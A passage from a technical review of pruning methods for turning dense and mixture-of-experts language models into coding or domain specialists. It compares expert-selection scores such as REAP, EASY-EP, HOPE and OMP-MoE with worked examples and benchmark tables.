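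They did not run a general benchmark outside the two domains, which is a strange omission for a method meant to preserve general ability. Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains*, later did so while testing a method of their own, MixCal. MixCal feeds SparseGPT a blend of the two kinds of text. It takes the activations X_d from a domain example and X_g from a general one, and combines them as

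Z = √α · X_d + √(1 − α) · X_g

With α at 0.5, both count equally. SparseGPT then uses Z to determine which weights to delete and how to adjust the rest. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity. D-Pruner and MixCal each have two general scores, one for the legal version and one for the biomedical version.

| Method | General | Legal | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 67.8 | 55.1 | 60.8 |
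| Wanda, general text | 60.6 | 35.0 | 42.4 |
| SparseGPT, general text | 62.6 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
| D-Pruner | 57.2 / 59.1 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| MixCal | 62.2 / 63.4 | 48.8 | 52.6 |

D-Pruner did slightly better than SparseGPT in the target domains but worse on general tests, even though its penalty was meant to preserve general performance. It also took 9.3 hours on average, compared with half an hour for MixCal. Williams and colleagues were comparing their own method, MixCal, with a rival, but they tuned D-Pruner's settings and left MixCal at its default.

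MixCal kept 89% of the legal score and 87% of the biomedical score, and did no more general damage than ordinary SparseGPT. Some of the legal gain probably came from including training examples from two of the three legal benchmarks in the calibration text. On the third, MixCal beat SparseGPT by 2.7 points, compared with 8.7 points on the legal average. The biomedical gain was just as large on subjects missing from the calibration set. Adding domain text to SparseGPT's calibration set, without the blending formula, produced all of the improvement in legal perplexity and over half of the improvement in biomedical perplexity.

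These findings agree with the coding results, although they aren't evidence about code. In both cases, domain text improves performance in the domain a good deal and reduces it only a little elsewhere. That suits someone who wants a useful small model better than someone who wants a narrow one.

### Compression that frees memory

All of the results so far come from models pruned by setting scattered weights to zero, which saves no memory at these sparsity levels without special support. Puccioni and colleagues suggest that their coding sub-models could run faster and on consumer machines, but they didn't measure memory use or speed.

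They also expect their findings to carry over to regular patterns such as 2:4 sparsity, which some chips support, but these patterns reduce accuracy further. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-7B scored 54.2% when Wanda removed half the weights without a fixed pattern, and 48.5% under the 2:4 rule. Under 2:4, MixCal's legal score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48.8 to 41.5 and its biomedical score from 52.6 to 42.4, leaving 75% and 70% of the unpruned model's accuracy.

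In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by deleting whole neurons, by which they mean rows or columns of any weight matrix. Their method, Cus-Prun, specifies the target model by language, domain and task, for example Korean, law and summarization.

1. Collect documents for each of the three. The Korean set covers many domains and tasks, the legal set many languages and tasks, and the summarization set many languages and domains. In the first experiments, GPT-4o wrote 50 documents for each.
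2. Measure how much a layer's output changes when each neuron is missing. A neuron is irrelevant to Korean if it ranks near the bottom on every document in the Korean set, and likewise for the other two.
3. Delete the neurons that are irrelevant to all three.

The method therefore keeps neurons that matter for Korean text in general, even if they have nothing to do with law, so it protects a lot of general ability by design.

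Zhao and colleagues claim minimal loss in both domain expertise and general ability. The scores below are from before and after their main experiments removed 25% of the parameters. The domain tests cover medicine, finance, social media and online shopping. The general average combines science questions, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Domain tests | General average | GSM8K alone |
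|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.8 → 53.2 | 64.1 → 51.4 | 58.3 → 37.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 60.8 → 56.0 | 67.2 → 51.6 | 68.5 → 43.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 38.0 → 33.1 | 45.1 → 39.7 | 31.4 → 20.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 76.8 → 70.3 | 81.9 → 62.7 | 82.7 → 53.2 |

The models lost 8% to 13% of their domain scores, 12% to 23% of their general scores, and in every case over a third of their GSM8K scores. These losses are not minimal, especially for a cut of only a quarter. The claim makes more sense relative to the three other methods tested, the best of which left Llama3-8B with a general average of 22.3, while two scored zero on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues did not test a coding domain, but GSM8K is probably the best guide to how coding would fare, because the model has to write out its answer in several steps.

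They also report that Llama3-8B with 45% pruned ran 1.8 times as fast and still scored 48.4 on MMLU, compared with 51.9 at 25% and 63.1 unpruned. Pruning the first 25% lowered the score by 11 points and the next 20% by only 3.5, which is odd because damage usually accelerates. For these deeper cuts, they combined Cus-Prun with layer removal. The tests only asked the model to choose answers or labels, which can hide a loss of writing ability.

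A newer pruning method, tested on a newer model, has not obviously solved the problem. *WUSPruner* (2026) removed a quarter of Qwen3.5-9B in whole units, using maths and code as the calibration text. The pruned model scored 52.1 on MMLU, compared with 45.0 for a version of Wanda that removes whole units. But Llama3-8B, an older model of similar size, scored 63.1 unpruned in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The test set-ups may differ, but the gap is reason to check whether a smaller unpruned model would work better.

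An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Deleting a quarter of the weights as whole neurons saves about 4 GB, and 2:4 sparsity saves about 7 GB on a chip that supports it. Without retraining, models have lost over a third of their score on multi-step maths after the neuron deletion, and a quarter or more of their accuracy in the target domain after 2:4 sparsity. Some coding sub-models keep nearly 90% of their ability, but their zeros are scattered, which saves no memory on most machines.

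## How are experts chosen for a coding-only model?

Deleting whole experts from an MoE model frees memory on any machine, unlike setting scattered weights to zero in a dense model. The developer still has to decide which experts a coding model needs, and selection methods differ mainly in how they score experts on code.

### The procedure

1. Assemble a calibration set of coding text. Dong and colleagues used 25 programming problems, along with the answers that DeepSeek-R1 itself had written. Lasby and colleagues used a public collection of coding instructions and answers. For their largest models they added examples of tool calls and records of a model fixing bugs in software projects.
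2. Run the text through the model once. For every token in every layer, record which experts the router picks, the gate value of each one, and the norm (the overall size) of its output.
3. Turn these records into one score per expert.
4. Rank the experts in each layer and keep the top ones, for example 128 of 256.
5. Delete the rest. The software cuts their slices out of the stack of matrices that holds the layer's experts, and removes their rows from the router.
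6. If a layer now has fewer experts than the router normally picks for a token, lower that number to fit.

*It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the last two steps in this form. The whole procedure needs no training, so it takes little more compute than running the model on the calibration text once.

The kind of coding text used for calibration matters. Dong and colleagues' pruned model wrote better programs when the calibration set contained problems with the model's own answers than when it contained the problems alone or ordinary code from pre-training data. In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) calibrated three models on short coding exercises and again on records of bug fixing. The two lists of experts to delete had an average Jaccard index of about 0.6, so roughly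 three quarters of each list was the same. Repeating the selection with the same kind of text gave almost identical lists. Different kinds of coding therefore rely on somewhat different experts, and a developer should calibrate on the kind of work the model will do.

Deleting an expert also changes what the remaining ones do. The router gives every expert a raw score z and picks the highest few. In many models it then computes the gate values as

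gⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ), summed over the picked experts k

so that they add up to 1. Suppose a router picks two experts per token, and three experts have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first two get gate values of 0.73 and 0.27. If the developer has deleted the second expert, the third takes its place, and the gate values become 0.88 and 0.12. If the developer has deleted the first, the second expert's gate value jumps from 0.27 to 0.73, although nothing about that expert has changed.

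Lasby and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. Substitution error comes from using a replacement expert's output instead of the deleted expert's, and renormalization error comes from rescaling the remaining experts' outputs. They treat substitution as the larger problem because rescaling changes only how strongly the remaining outputs count. Tseng and colleagues add that the rescaling is usually mild, since pruning mostly removes experts with low gate values and the replacements were already close to being selected.

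### Four ways to score an expert

Let Xⱼ be the set of calibration tokens for which the router picks expert j. For a token x in that set, gⱼ(x) is the expert's gate value and ‖fⱼ(x)‖ is the norm of its output. Four common scores are:

- Routing frequency: |Xⱼ|, the number of tokens in the set
- Gate mass: Σ gⱼ(x)
- Summed gate times norm: Σ gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖
- REAP: (1/|Xⱼ|) · Σ gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖

All the sums are over the tokens in Xⱼ. The third score is the core of Dong and colleagues' method, EASY-EP. Lasby and colleagues' method, REAP, divides the same sum by the number of tokens routed to the expert.

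These scores can lead to different selections even in a tiny layer. In this example, a layer has four experts, its router picks two per token, and 100 tokens run through it. That gives 200 activations and, because the gate values for each token add up to 1, a total gate mass of 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, every expert's output always has the same norm. The developer wants to keep two experts, and the table shows in bold the two selected using each score.

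| Expert | Frequency | Gate mass | Output norm | Summed gate × norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | **30** | 2 | **60** | **1.00** |
| B | **80** | 28 | 1 | **28** | 0.35 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 | 24 | **2.40** |
| D | 50 | **36** | 0.5 | 18 | 0.36 |

Ranking by frequency puts B first because the router picks it for 80 of the 100 tokens. But B's average gate value is only 0.35, so it usually gets less weight than the other expert picked for the same token. Ranking by gate mass accounts for this and puts D above B, because D's gate value averages 0.72 when the router picks it. D's outputs are so small, though, that it adds little even with a high gate value. Multiplying the gate value by the norm of the expert's output measures how much the expert adds, and D ranks last by that measure.

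The last two columns rank C differently. The router picks C for only ten tokens, but C adds 2.4 each time, far more than any other expert. C ranks below B by the sum because B adds a little on many tokens. C ranks first by REAP, which doesn't depend on how often the router picks an expert.

Lasby and colleagues chose the average on purpose. They wanted to protect specialists that the router rarely uses but that matter a great deal when it does. They also derive the score from a limit on the substitution error. If expert i replaces the deleted expert j on some token, the error from the swap is at most

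gⱼ · (‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖)

The replacement varies from token to token, so it can't be known in advance, but gⱼ · ‖fⱼ‖ can be measured. Deleting experts for which this product is small keeps the first part of the limit low and tends to shrink the multiplier on the second part too.

The derivation covers only the damage to a token that uses the deleted expert, so it doesn't establish that an average is the best way to limit the total damage over a text. In the example, REAP deletes B and D, which together contributed 46, while ranking by the sum would delete C and D, which contributed 42. Keeping C instead of B is better if ten badly damaged tokens do more harm than 80 slightly damaged ones. That might be true in code, since one wrong token can break a whole program.

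REAP can also keep experts that a coding-only model doesn't need. Expert C might handle regular expressions, which are rare in code but essential where they occur, or it might handle Spanish and be active only because a few calibration samples had Spanish comments. REAP would keep it in either case. All four scores measure what an expert does on code, so they can't distinguish an expert used only for code from one used for every subject unless the developer also scores the experts on other text and compares the results.

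### Token weights and mixed domains in EASY-EP

EASY-EP adds a weight for each token. In a transformer, the experts' combined output is added to the vector h that entered the layer, giving a new vector h′. Dong and colleagues found that on some tokens the experts barely change the vector, with a similarity of over 99% between h and h′, while on others they change it substantially. They define the token's weight as

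s = 1 − cos(h, h′)

and the full EASY-EP score as Σ s(x) · gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A token with a cosine of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a cosine of 0.8 gets 0.2, so the second counts 20 times as much. The reasoning is that choosing the wrong experts can't do much harm where the right ones hardly matter.

When Dong and colleagues kept only 64 of DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts per layer, leaving out either the norms or the token weights lowered the score on all six tests. Frequency and gate mass are nearly interchangeable, since their lists of the top 128 experts were about 90% the same. EASY-EP's list differed considerably from both.

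The better score, EASY-EP, also makes coding look less separable from other subjects. Its top experts for code, maths and science overlapped more than the top experts by gate mass did. Deleting the "code-only" experts lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score by nearly 8 points when Dong and colleagues identified them by gate mass, but by 1 point when they used EASY-EP. They suspect this is because more overlap leaves fewer code-only experts to delete. Some experts add a lot to the output whatever the subject, and a score that accounts for output size will tend to keep them.

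A developer who wants to keep two abilities, such as code and maths, can combine each expert's scores from both domains. Dong and colleagues divide an expert's score in each domain by its layer's total for that domain, then average the results across domains. Without the division, the ranking would largely depend on the domain with the longest texts or the largest outputs.

### Merging experts instead of deleting them

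Merging seems less wasteful than pruning. It replaces each group of similar experts with one expert whose weights are an average of the members' weights. In two well-known methods, M-SMoE and HC-SMoE, experts that the router uses more often count for more in the average, and the merged expert receives the sum of its members' gate values.

Lasby and colleagues argue that this causes an error that pruning avoids. Take two experts, i and j. Together they contribute

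gᵢfᵢ + gⱼfⱼ = (gᵢ + gⱼ) · [ r·fᵢ + (1 − r)·fⱼ ], where r = gᵢ / (gᵢ + gⱼ)

The mixing ratio r varies, because the router weights the two experts differently for each token. A merged expert has to use some fixed ratio α instead, so its squared error on a token is

(gᵢ + gⱼ)² · (r − α)² · ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

If r is 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on the next, the best compromise is α = 0.5, and the merged expert's output is off by 0.4 of the gap between the two experts' outputs on both tokens. No α removes this error unless r is constant or the two experts produce the same output. After pruning, the router can still weight each surviving expert separately. Pruning also directly affects only the tokens that would have used the deleted expert, while merging affects tokens that use either expert.

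The argument depends on several simplifications:

- It treats the merged expert's output as a fixed average of the two original outputs. Real methods average the weights, and since experts are not linear functions, the result can be different.
- To conclude that the error grows with the variance of r, it assumes that the three factors in the formula are only weakly correlated.
- It assumes that the merged expert gets the summed gate values, and that nobody trains the model afterwards.

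The damage from merging two experts also depends on how often the router picks both for the same token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. If it picked at random, only about 3% of the tokens that used at least one of two given experts would use both. For the other 97%, r is 0 or 1, and the merged model uses a blend where the original used only one of the two. Most of the damage may therefore come from blending dissimilar experts rather than from losing fine control over the mixture.

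Even in this analysis, merging is sometimes better than pruning. If two experts are near duplicates, merging them does almost no harm, while deleting one brings in a third expert that may behave quite differently. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither technique is always better, but they expect pruning to do better in models with many small experts, where the mixing ratios vary a lot and each deleted expert has a small gate value.

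Measurements by Lasby and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate experts are rare. The experts that merging methods grouped together differed in their weights far more than a model does before and after fine-tuning, where averaging usually works. In late layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, merging shrank the spread of the experts' average outputs by a factor of up to 100, while pruning roughly preserved it. The merging method HC-SMoE left many experts unmerged and put the rest into a few groups of dozens, so its better results came from something close to pruning. When Lasby and colleagues limited each group to 32 experts, coding scores fell sharply. Merged models still scored well on multiple-choice exams, which may be why earlier papers preferred merging.

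### Grouping experts that do the same job

Similarity between experts can also guide deletion. If two experts have high scores but do nearly the same thing, a ranking keeps both, even though one might be enough. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Driven Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, designed a two-stage method, C-PRUNE, to find such redundancy.

1. Within each layer, average every expert's output over the calibration text, which gives one vector per expert. Start with each expert in a cluster of its own, join the two most similar clusters, and repeat until the target number remains.
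2. Compare the clusters from all the layers on a common scale of importance, and remove the redundant ones wherever they are.

The abstract describes the first stage as a comparison of the experts' parameters, but the method section describes a comparison of their outputs. Outputs are more relevant for a coding model, because two experts that behave alike on code can be treated as duplicates even if they behave very differently on poetry. But comparing averages over a whole text can miss large differences, since two experts could have the same average output and still differ on nearly every token.

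Besides pruning, C-PRUNE combines the weights of the experts in each final cluster and averages their router rows, adding a little random noise. It doesn't sum gate values, so Lasby and colleagues' formula doesn't apply exactly, but a single fixed expert still replaces several. A later version, *Domain-Specific Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Yao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presents C-PRUNE as a way to build domain models and emphasises medicine. The original results for code are discouraging, since both models that Guo and colleagues tested lost a third or more of their HumanEval score when C-PRUNE removed about a fifth of their experts.

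### Experts that work together

Scoring each expert separately ignores how experts work in combination. A thorough method would test every possible set of experts to keep and choose the one that changes the layer's output least. Mixtral has eight experts per layer, so there are only 70 ways to keep four. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 per layer, and there are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to keep 128 of them, so researchers need a shortcut.

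Tseng and colleagues' method, HOPE, takes pairs of experts into account. Suppose a developer must delete two of three experts, U, V and W. One token uses U and V, which each contribute 1 (gate value times norm). Another token uses W, which contributes 1.2, and a fourth expert that will stay. We can measure the damage by squaring each token's total loss and adding the results. REAP deletes U and V because they have the lowest scores, so the first token loses both of its experts and the damage is (1 + 1)² = 4. Deleting U and W instead gives 1² + 1.2² = 2.44, because the losses fall on different tokens.

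To find such cases, HOPE builds a table F for each layer, with a row and a column for every expert. The entry for experts i and j is

Fᵢⱼ = the average of gᵢ‖fᵢ‖ · gⱼ‖fⱼ‖ over the tokens that use both

HOPE then searches for the set of experts to delete that has the smallest total of F over all pairs in the set, including each expert paired with itself. Finding the exact answer would again take too long, so HOPE allows experts to be partly deleted, solves that easier problem in a second or two per layer, and rounds the result. The entries that pair an expert with itself are nearly the squares of the REAP scores. When Tseng and colleagues set all the other entries to zero, HOPE chose the same experts as REAP. REAP leaves out a good deal by ignoring the entries for pairs of different experts, which in GLM-4.5-Air, one of the models they tested, were on average a third as large as the self-pairs.

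Tseng and colleagues prove that the substitution error can't exceed the squared loss times (1 + ρ)², where ρ is the largest output norm in the layer divided by the smallest. This bound is loose. With the norms in the earlier table, ρ would be 8, and the error could be up to 81 times the squared loss, though they say the real gap is much smaller. The proof also doesn't cover the version they use in practice, which averages each entry over only the tokens that use both experts, as REAP does for single experts. The better argument for HOPE is that it beat REAP on long software tasks every time they deleted half the experts, by 2.8 points on average, although calibration took 6% to 7% longer.

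HOPE uses only the sizes of the outputs, so it treats two experts that cancel each other out as if they reinforced each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, work with the full output vectors instead. Their method starts from an empty layer and adds back one expert at a time, always the one that brings the layer's output closest to the original. If R is the part of the output still missing and Vₑ is expert e's contribution over all the calibration tokens, adding e reduces the squared error by

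2⟨R, Vₑ⟩ − ‖Vₑ‖²

The first term is large when the expert's contribution points in the direction of the part of the layer's output that is still missing. For example, if three experts contribute (4, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 2) for a single token, the layer's output is (1, 2). If only one expert can stay, a score based on size keeps the first, which leaves a squared error of 13. OMP-MoE keeps the third, which leaves a squared error of 1.

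OMP-MoE recalculates R after adding each expert, so it is less likely to choose an expert that duplicates one already chosen. The search took 641 seconds on Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 21,301 for an earlier method that evaluates combinations of experts. But the calculation treats a deleted expert as missing and leaves the other gate values unchanged, whereas a real router selects a replacement and rescales all the gate values. OMP-MoE therefore represents the original layer's output more exactly than HOPE does, but it doesn't exactly predict the pruned layer's output. Li and colleagues tested it mainly on multiple-choice exams, which are weak evidence of how well a pruned model writes code.

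### Should every layer lose the same number?

Most of these methods delete the same share of experts from each layer. Li and colleagues argue against this because they found that some layers need far more experts than others to reproduce their output. Their method scores each layer by combining the remaining error with a penalty for losing experts that had a large share of the gate mass. Each layer starts with one expert, and the method adds the others one at a time to whichever layer's score would fall the most.

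Dong and colleagues tried a simpler version with EASY-EP, putting each layer's scores on a common scale and ranking all the model's experts together. When they kept half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, its maths score didn't change, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 61% to 44%. They recommend keeping the same share of experts in every layer, which also makes the model easier to deploy. This result doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' approach, because a score that works within a layer may not be comparable between layers, and OMP-MoE measures each layer's error directly.

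Goel and colleagues keep the share fixed but try to use information from across the layers in the score. Their method, MAESTRO, counts how often each expert in one layer is followed by each expert in the next, and turns the counts into probabilities. It then calculates how often an endless random walk with those probabilities would visit each expert, and deletes the least visited. This score is in effect routing frequency, the simplest of the four in the table, measured on text that the model generates itself. Every token uses the same number of experts in each layer, so the number of transitions to and from an expert is proportional to how often the router picked it. The walk therefore visits experts in proportion to their routing frequency, apart from small effects where texts begin and end. Goel and colleagues report better results than REAP, but they fine-tuned the models after pruning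 and didn't test them on code.

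## How much coding ability survives?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can usually lose half its experts and still solve almost as many short programming problems as before, if the experts to remove are chosen using a good selection score and code as the calibration text. Researchers have found this in models with 26 billion to a trillion parameters. Removing more than half does much more damage, and some models lose a good deal of their coding ability even at half.

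### Halving the largest models

Lasby and colleagues pruned Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 with REAP, which ranks experts by their average contribution when the router selects them. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. Eval+ consists of short Python problems like those in HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Model | Experts deleted | Eval+ | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
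| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 84.1 | 43.1 | 54.0 |
| | 25% | 83.1 | 41.6 | 54.0 |
| | 50% | 82.2 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | None | 82.8 | 43.4 | 55.4 |
| | 25% | 84.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| | 50% | 81.9 | 42.9 | 57.6 |

The paper reports a loss of at most 2% on code generation with half the experts removed. The 2% seems to mean percentage points, since Qwen3-Coder's average score on Eval+ and LiveCodeBench fell by 1.7 points, which is 2.7% of its original score. Kimi-K2's average fell by 0.7 points. On the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the pruned Qwen3-Coder solved nine fewer than the original, and the pruned Kimi-K2 solved 11 more. Each figure comes from a single calibration run, so Kimi-K2's gain isn't evidence that pruning helped.

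Qwen3-Coder was a coding model before pruning, so its result doesn't show that a developer can extract a coding specialist from a general model. Kimi-K2 is better evidence because it is a general model and lost even less coding ability. Both pruned models are still too large for an ordinary computer. Half of Qwen3-Coder takes more than 240 GB at the eight bits per weight used in these tests.

The smaller models that Lasby and colleagues tested lost an average of 6.9% on coding when REAP removed half their experts. However, larger models did not always lose less. The average score on Eval+ and LiveCodeBench fell from 58.0 to 51.5 for GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion parameters, but only from 55.8 to 54.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion.

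### From a half to a quarter

Dong and colleagues pruned two general models with their EASY-EP method, calibrated on programming problems. The scores are percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Model | All 256 experts | 128 experts | 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.32 | 61.11 | 42.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 48.50 | 46.71 | 27.99 |

Both models kept about 96% of their score with half the experts. With a quarter of them, DeepSeek-R1 kept 67% and DeepSeek-V3 58%.

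These results depended heavily on the calibration text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.32 when Dong and colleagues used ordinary code from pre-training data to choose which 128 experts to keep, and zero when they used general web pages. Similarly, calibrating on C4 web text left several of Lasby and colleagues' pruned models unable to solve any coding problems.

The form of the calibration text can matter more than its subject. Choosing the experts with science questions and DeepSeek-R1's own answers gave a LiveCodeBench score of 53.59, well above the score from using ordinary code. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it writes a program, and ordinary code contains none of that reasoning.

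The comparisons with simpler selection methods are less trustworthy. In Dong and colleagues' main results, DeepSeek-R1 solved 14.97% of the problems when gate mass determined which 64 experts to keep. In a later test of what seems to be the same set-up, it solved none. The LiveCodeBench figures for EASY-EP on DeepSeek-R1 are consistent throughout the paper.

Li and colleagues compared three good methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, calibrating each on the same code. The full model scored 93.3% on HumanEval, which is the original version of HumanEval+ and has fewer tests per problem. With half the experts, it scored 89.6% using their OMP-MoE method, 87.8% using REAP and 87.2% using EASY-EP. The OMP-MoE model solved three more of the 164 problems than the REAP model and six fewer than the full model.

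Tseng and colleagues found much larger losses on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They compared REAP with HOPE, their method, which accounts for pairs of experts, and calibrated each on short coding exercises and on bug-fixing records. The unpruned model solved 64.3% of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Experts deleted | HOPE, exercises | REAP, exercises | HOPE, bug fixing | REAP, bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.7 | 64.5 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
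| 40% | 62.4 | 41.9 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| 50% | 48.0 | 28.5 | 53.0 | 51.3 |

Deleting a quarter of the experts lowered coding scores only a little, but deleting half lowered them by at least 11 points with either method and either calibration set. REAP's 28.5 is an average over three calibration runs with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so at this level of pruning the result also depends on which sample texts the developer happens to draw.

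The exact figures may be inaccurate. The unpruned model correctly answered only 0.35% of the trivia questions in the PopQA test, but 10.21% after HOPE deleted half its experts. Deleting experts can't add knowledge of trivia, so the evaluation probably mishandled some of the original model's answers, and it may also have mishandled some of the programs that model wrote.

### Two general models on a single machine

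A July 2026 preprint by Jha, an independent researcher, comes closest to the situation of a programmer who wants to run a coding model at home. It has not yet passed peer review. Jha pruned two general models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Gemma has 30 layers with 128 experts each, half as many per layer as Qwen. Each Gemma layer also has an ordinary feed-forward network that processes every token.

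The design was the same for both models:

- The calibration set held 717 coding instructions with answers, 358 conversations in which a model calls software tools, 358 records of a model fixing bugs, and 614 general conversations.
- Jha deleted the same share of experts from every layer, with no training afterwards.
- Every model, pruned or not, ran at eight bits per weight with its reasoning mode switched off. It always chose the most probable next token, so repeated runs gave identical programs.
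- Software checked that deleting no experts left the model's outputs unchanged, and that a pruned model gave the same outputs as the original with those experts blocked in the router.

The last check matters because a bug in the deletion code could easily look like damage from pruning. The comparison is cleaner and takes less compute with reasoning mode off, but many people use these models with it on, and the results may differ in that case.

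On Qwen, REAP gave the following percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Experts kept | Parameters | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 billion | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| 75% | 27.0 billion | 89.0 | 75.9 |
| 50% | 19.0 billion | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| 37.5% | 15.0 billion | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 10.9 billion | 78.7 | 65.9 |

With half the experts removed, the model solved five of the 164 HumanEval+ problems that the original had failed, and failed four that the original had solved. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 4.3, so a small real loss is quite possible. The loss was clear on MBPP+, which has more than twice as many problems. The pruned model solved nine that the original had failed but failed 26 that the original had solved, a net loss of 4.5 points.

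Jha suggests that MBPP+ covers a wider range of tasks and so relies on more experts. The calibration text may also have favoured HumanEval+. Its coding instructions came from Evol-CodeAlpaca, a public collection that Lasby, Li and Tseng and their colleagues also used. Jha found that nine HumanEval+ problems shared a run of 13 words or symbols with the calibration set, compared with two MBPP+ problems. Pruning doesn't train the model on the calibration text, so the model can't have memorised answers from it. But if the text resembles one benchmark more than another, the experts needed for that benchmark are more likely to survive.

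### The best score on one model fails on another

Jha compared five ways of choosing experts: REAP, random choice, gate mass (called "routing mass" in the preprint), the mean norm of an expert's output, and a new "domain-contrastive" score. The table gives HumanEval+ percentages.

| Selection criterion | Qwen, half kept | Qwen, a quarter kept | Gemma, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
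| REAP | 89.6 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| Mean output norm | 88.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 |
| Gate mass | 87.2 | collapsed | 89.0 |
| Domain-contrastive | 20.1 | collapsed | 64.0 |
| Random | 31.1 | collapsed | 9.1 |

"Collapsed" means that the model produced empty or endlessly repeating text and couldn't complete the coding test.

REAP was the best choice on Qwen, but on Gemma it lost 16.5 points with half the experts and solved no HumanEval+ problems with a quarter. Gate mass beat it on Gemma by 12.8 points (confidence interval 6.7 to 18.9). Gemma pruned by gate mass also scored 74.1% on MBPP+, against 74.9% for the original, so halving its experts this way did less measurable damage than halving Qwen's.

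On Gemma, only 52% of the experts kept by REAP were also kept by gate mass. Two random selections of half the experts would overlap by 50% on average, so the two scores are almost unrelated in this model. On Qwen, the overlap between norm-based and frequency-based selections was 56% to 64%. Jha doesn't claim to know why the ranking flips, but lists differences between the models that might be responsible, including the number and width of the experts, how the router scales their outputs, and the role of Gemma's extra feed-forward network.

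The preprint recommends trying several criteria on each new model and running real coding tests on the results. That seems right, though the reversal matters less to someone who only wants to delete half the experts. On Qwen at that level, gate mass trailed REAP by 2.4 points on HumanEval+, which is within the margin of error. By that test, gate mass would have been an acceptable choice on both models, and it failed badly only when three quarters of Qwen's experts were removed.

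The experts to keep must be chosen deliberately. Jha repeated the random selection with three seeds, and the halved Qwen models averaged 26.8% and the halved Gemma models 14.2%. If half the experts were duplicates of the other half, a random choice would have done far better.

### Why keeping the most code-specific experts fails

The obvious way to make a coding specialist is to keep the experts that matter more for code than for anything else. None of the usual scores does this. Jha designed the domain-contrastive score to fill the gap. For a text D, an expert's flow is its average contribution per token:

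F(D) = (1/|D|) · Σ g(x) · ‖f(x)‖

The sum runs over the tokens for which the router picks the expert, with g(x) as its gate value and ‖f(x)‖ as the norm of its output. The contrastive score compares the flow on the coding-heavy calibration set T with the flow on general conversation R:

S = F(T) / (F(R) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one expert has a flow of 10 on both the coding set and general conversation. Another has a flow of 0.3 on the coding set and 0.1 on general conversation. The first scores 1 and the second scores 3, so the developer keeps the second and deletes the first, although the first contributes over 30 times as much when the model writes code.

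Pruned this way to half its experts, Qwen fell into repetition and solved only 20.1% of HumanEval+, less than the randomly pruned model. Experts with a large flow on every kind of text seem to do work that all text needs, including code, such as keeping track of syntax and formatting.

A milder version worked better but still not well. Jha also tried the score

S = F(T)² / (F(T) + F(R))

which is the flow on the coding set multiplied by that set's share of the expert's total flow. In the example, the first expert now scores 5 and the second about 0.2, so the size of the contribution dominates again. With a quarter of Qwen's experts, this score reached 47.0% on HumanEval+, compared with 78.7% for REAP, which ignores the contrast altogether.

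Jha concludes that experts should be ranked primarily by the size of their contribution, and that their specificity to a domain can at most adjust the ranking. The Qwen results fit this conclusion well. The Gemma results are less clear, since the contrastive score beat the mean output norm on HumanEval+ (64.0% to 61.0%) but lost to it on MBPP+ (53.4% to 57.7%). Both did far worse than gate mass. A working coding model therefore has to include many experts that are not specific to coding, as the overlap between subjects in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B would suggest.

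### Perplexity can improve while the programs stop working

Jha's randomly halved Qwen model could barely program, even though its perplexity on code was better than the original's. It scored 57.9 points lower than the original on HumanEval+ and 49.5 points lower on MBPP+, so perplexity would have been a misleading way to choose between the models.

Pruning can seriously damage a model's coding ability while barely changing its perplexity. If pruning makes the right token ten times less likely at one position in every hundred and leaves the rest unchanged, perplexity is multiplied by 10^(1/100), a rise of 2.3%. But a 200-token function has two such positions on average, and a wrong token at either one can break the program.

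This explains why damage might not show up in perplexity, but not why perplexity would improve. Jha's explanation is that a random half of the experts preserves the overall distribution of outputs. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that the original model concentrates probability on its own way of writing and so scores worse on text that somebody else wrote, while a damaged model spreads its probability more widely and is penalized less.

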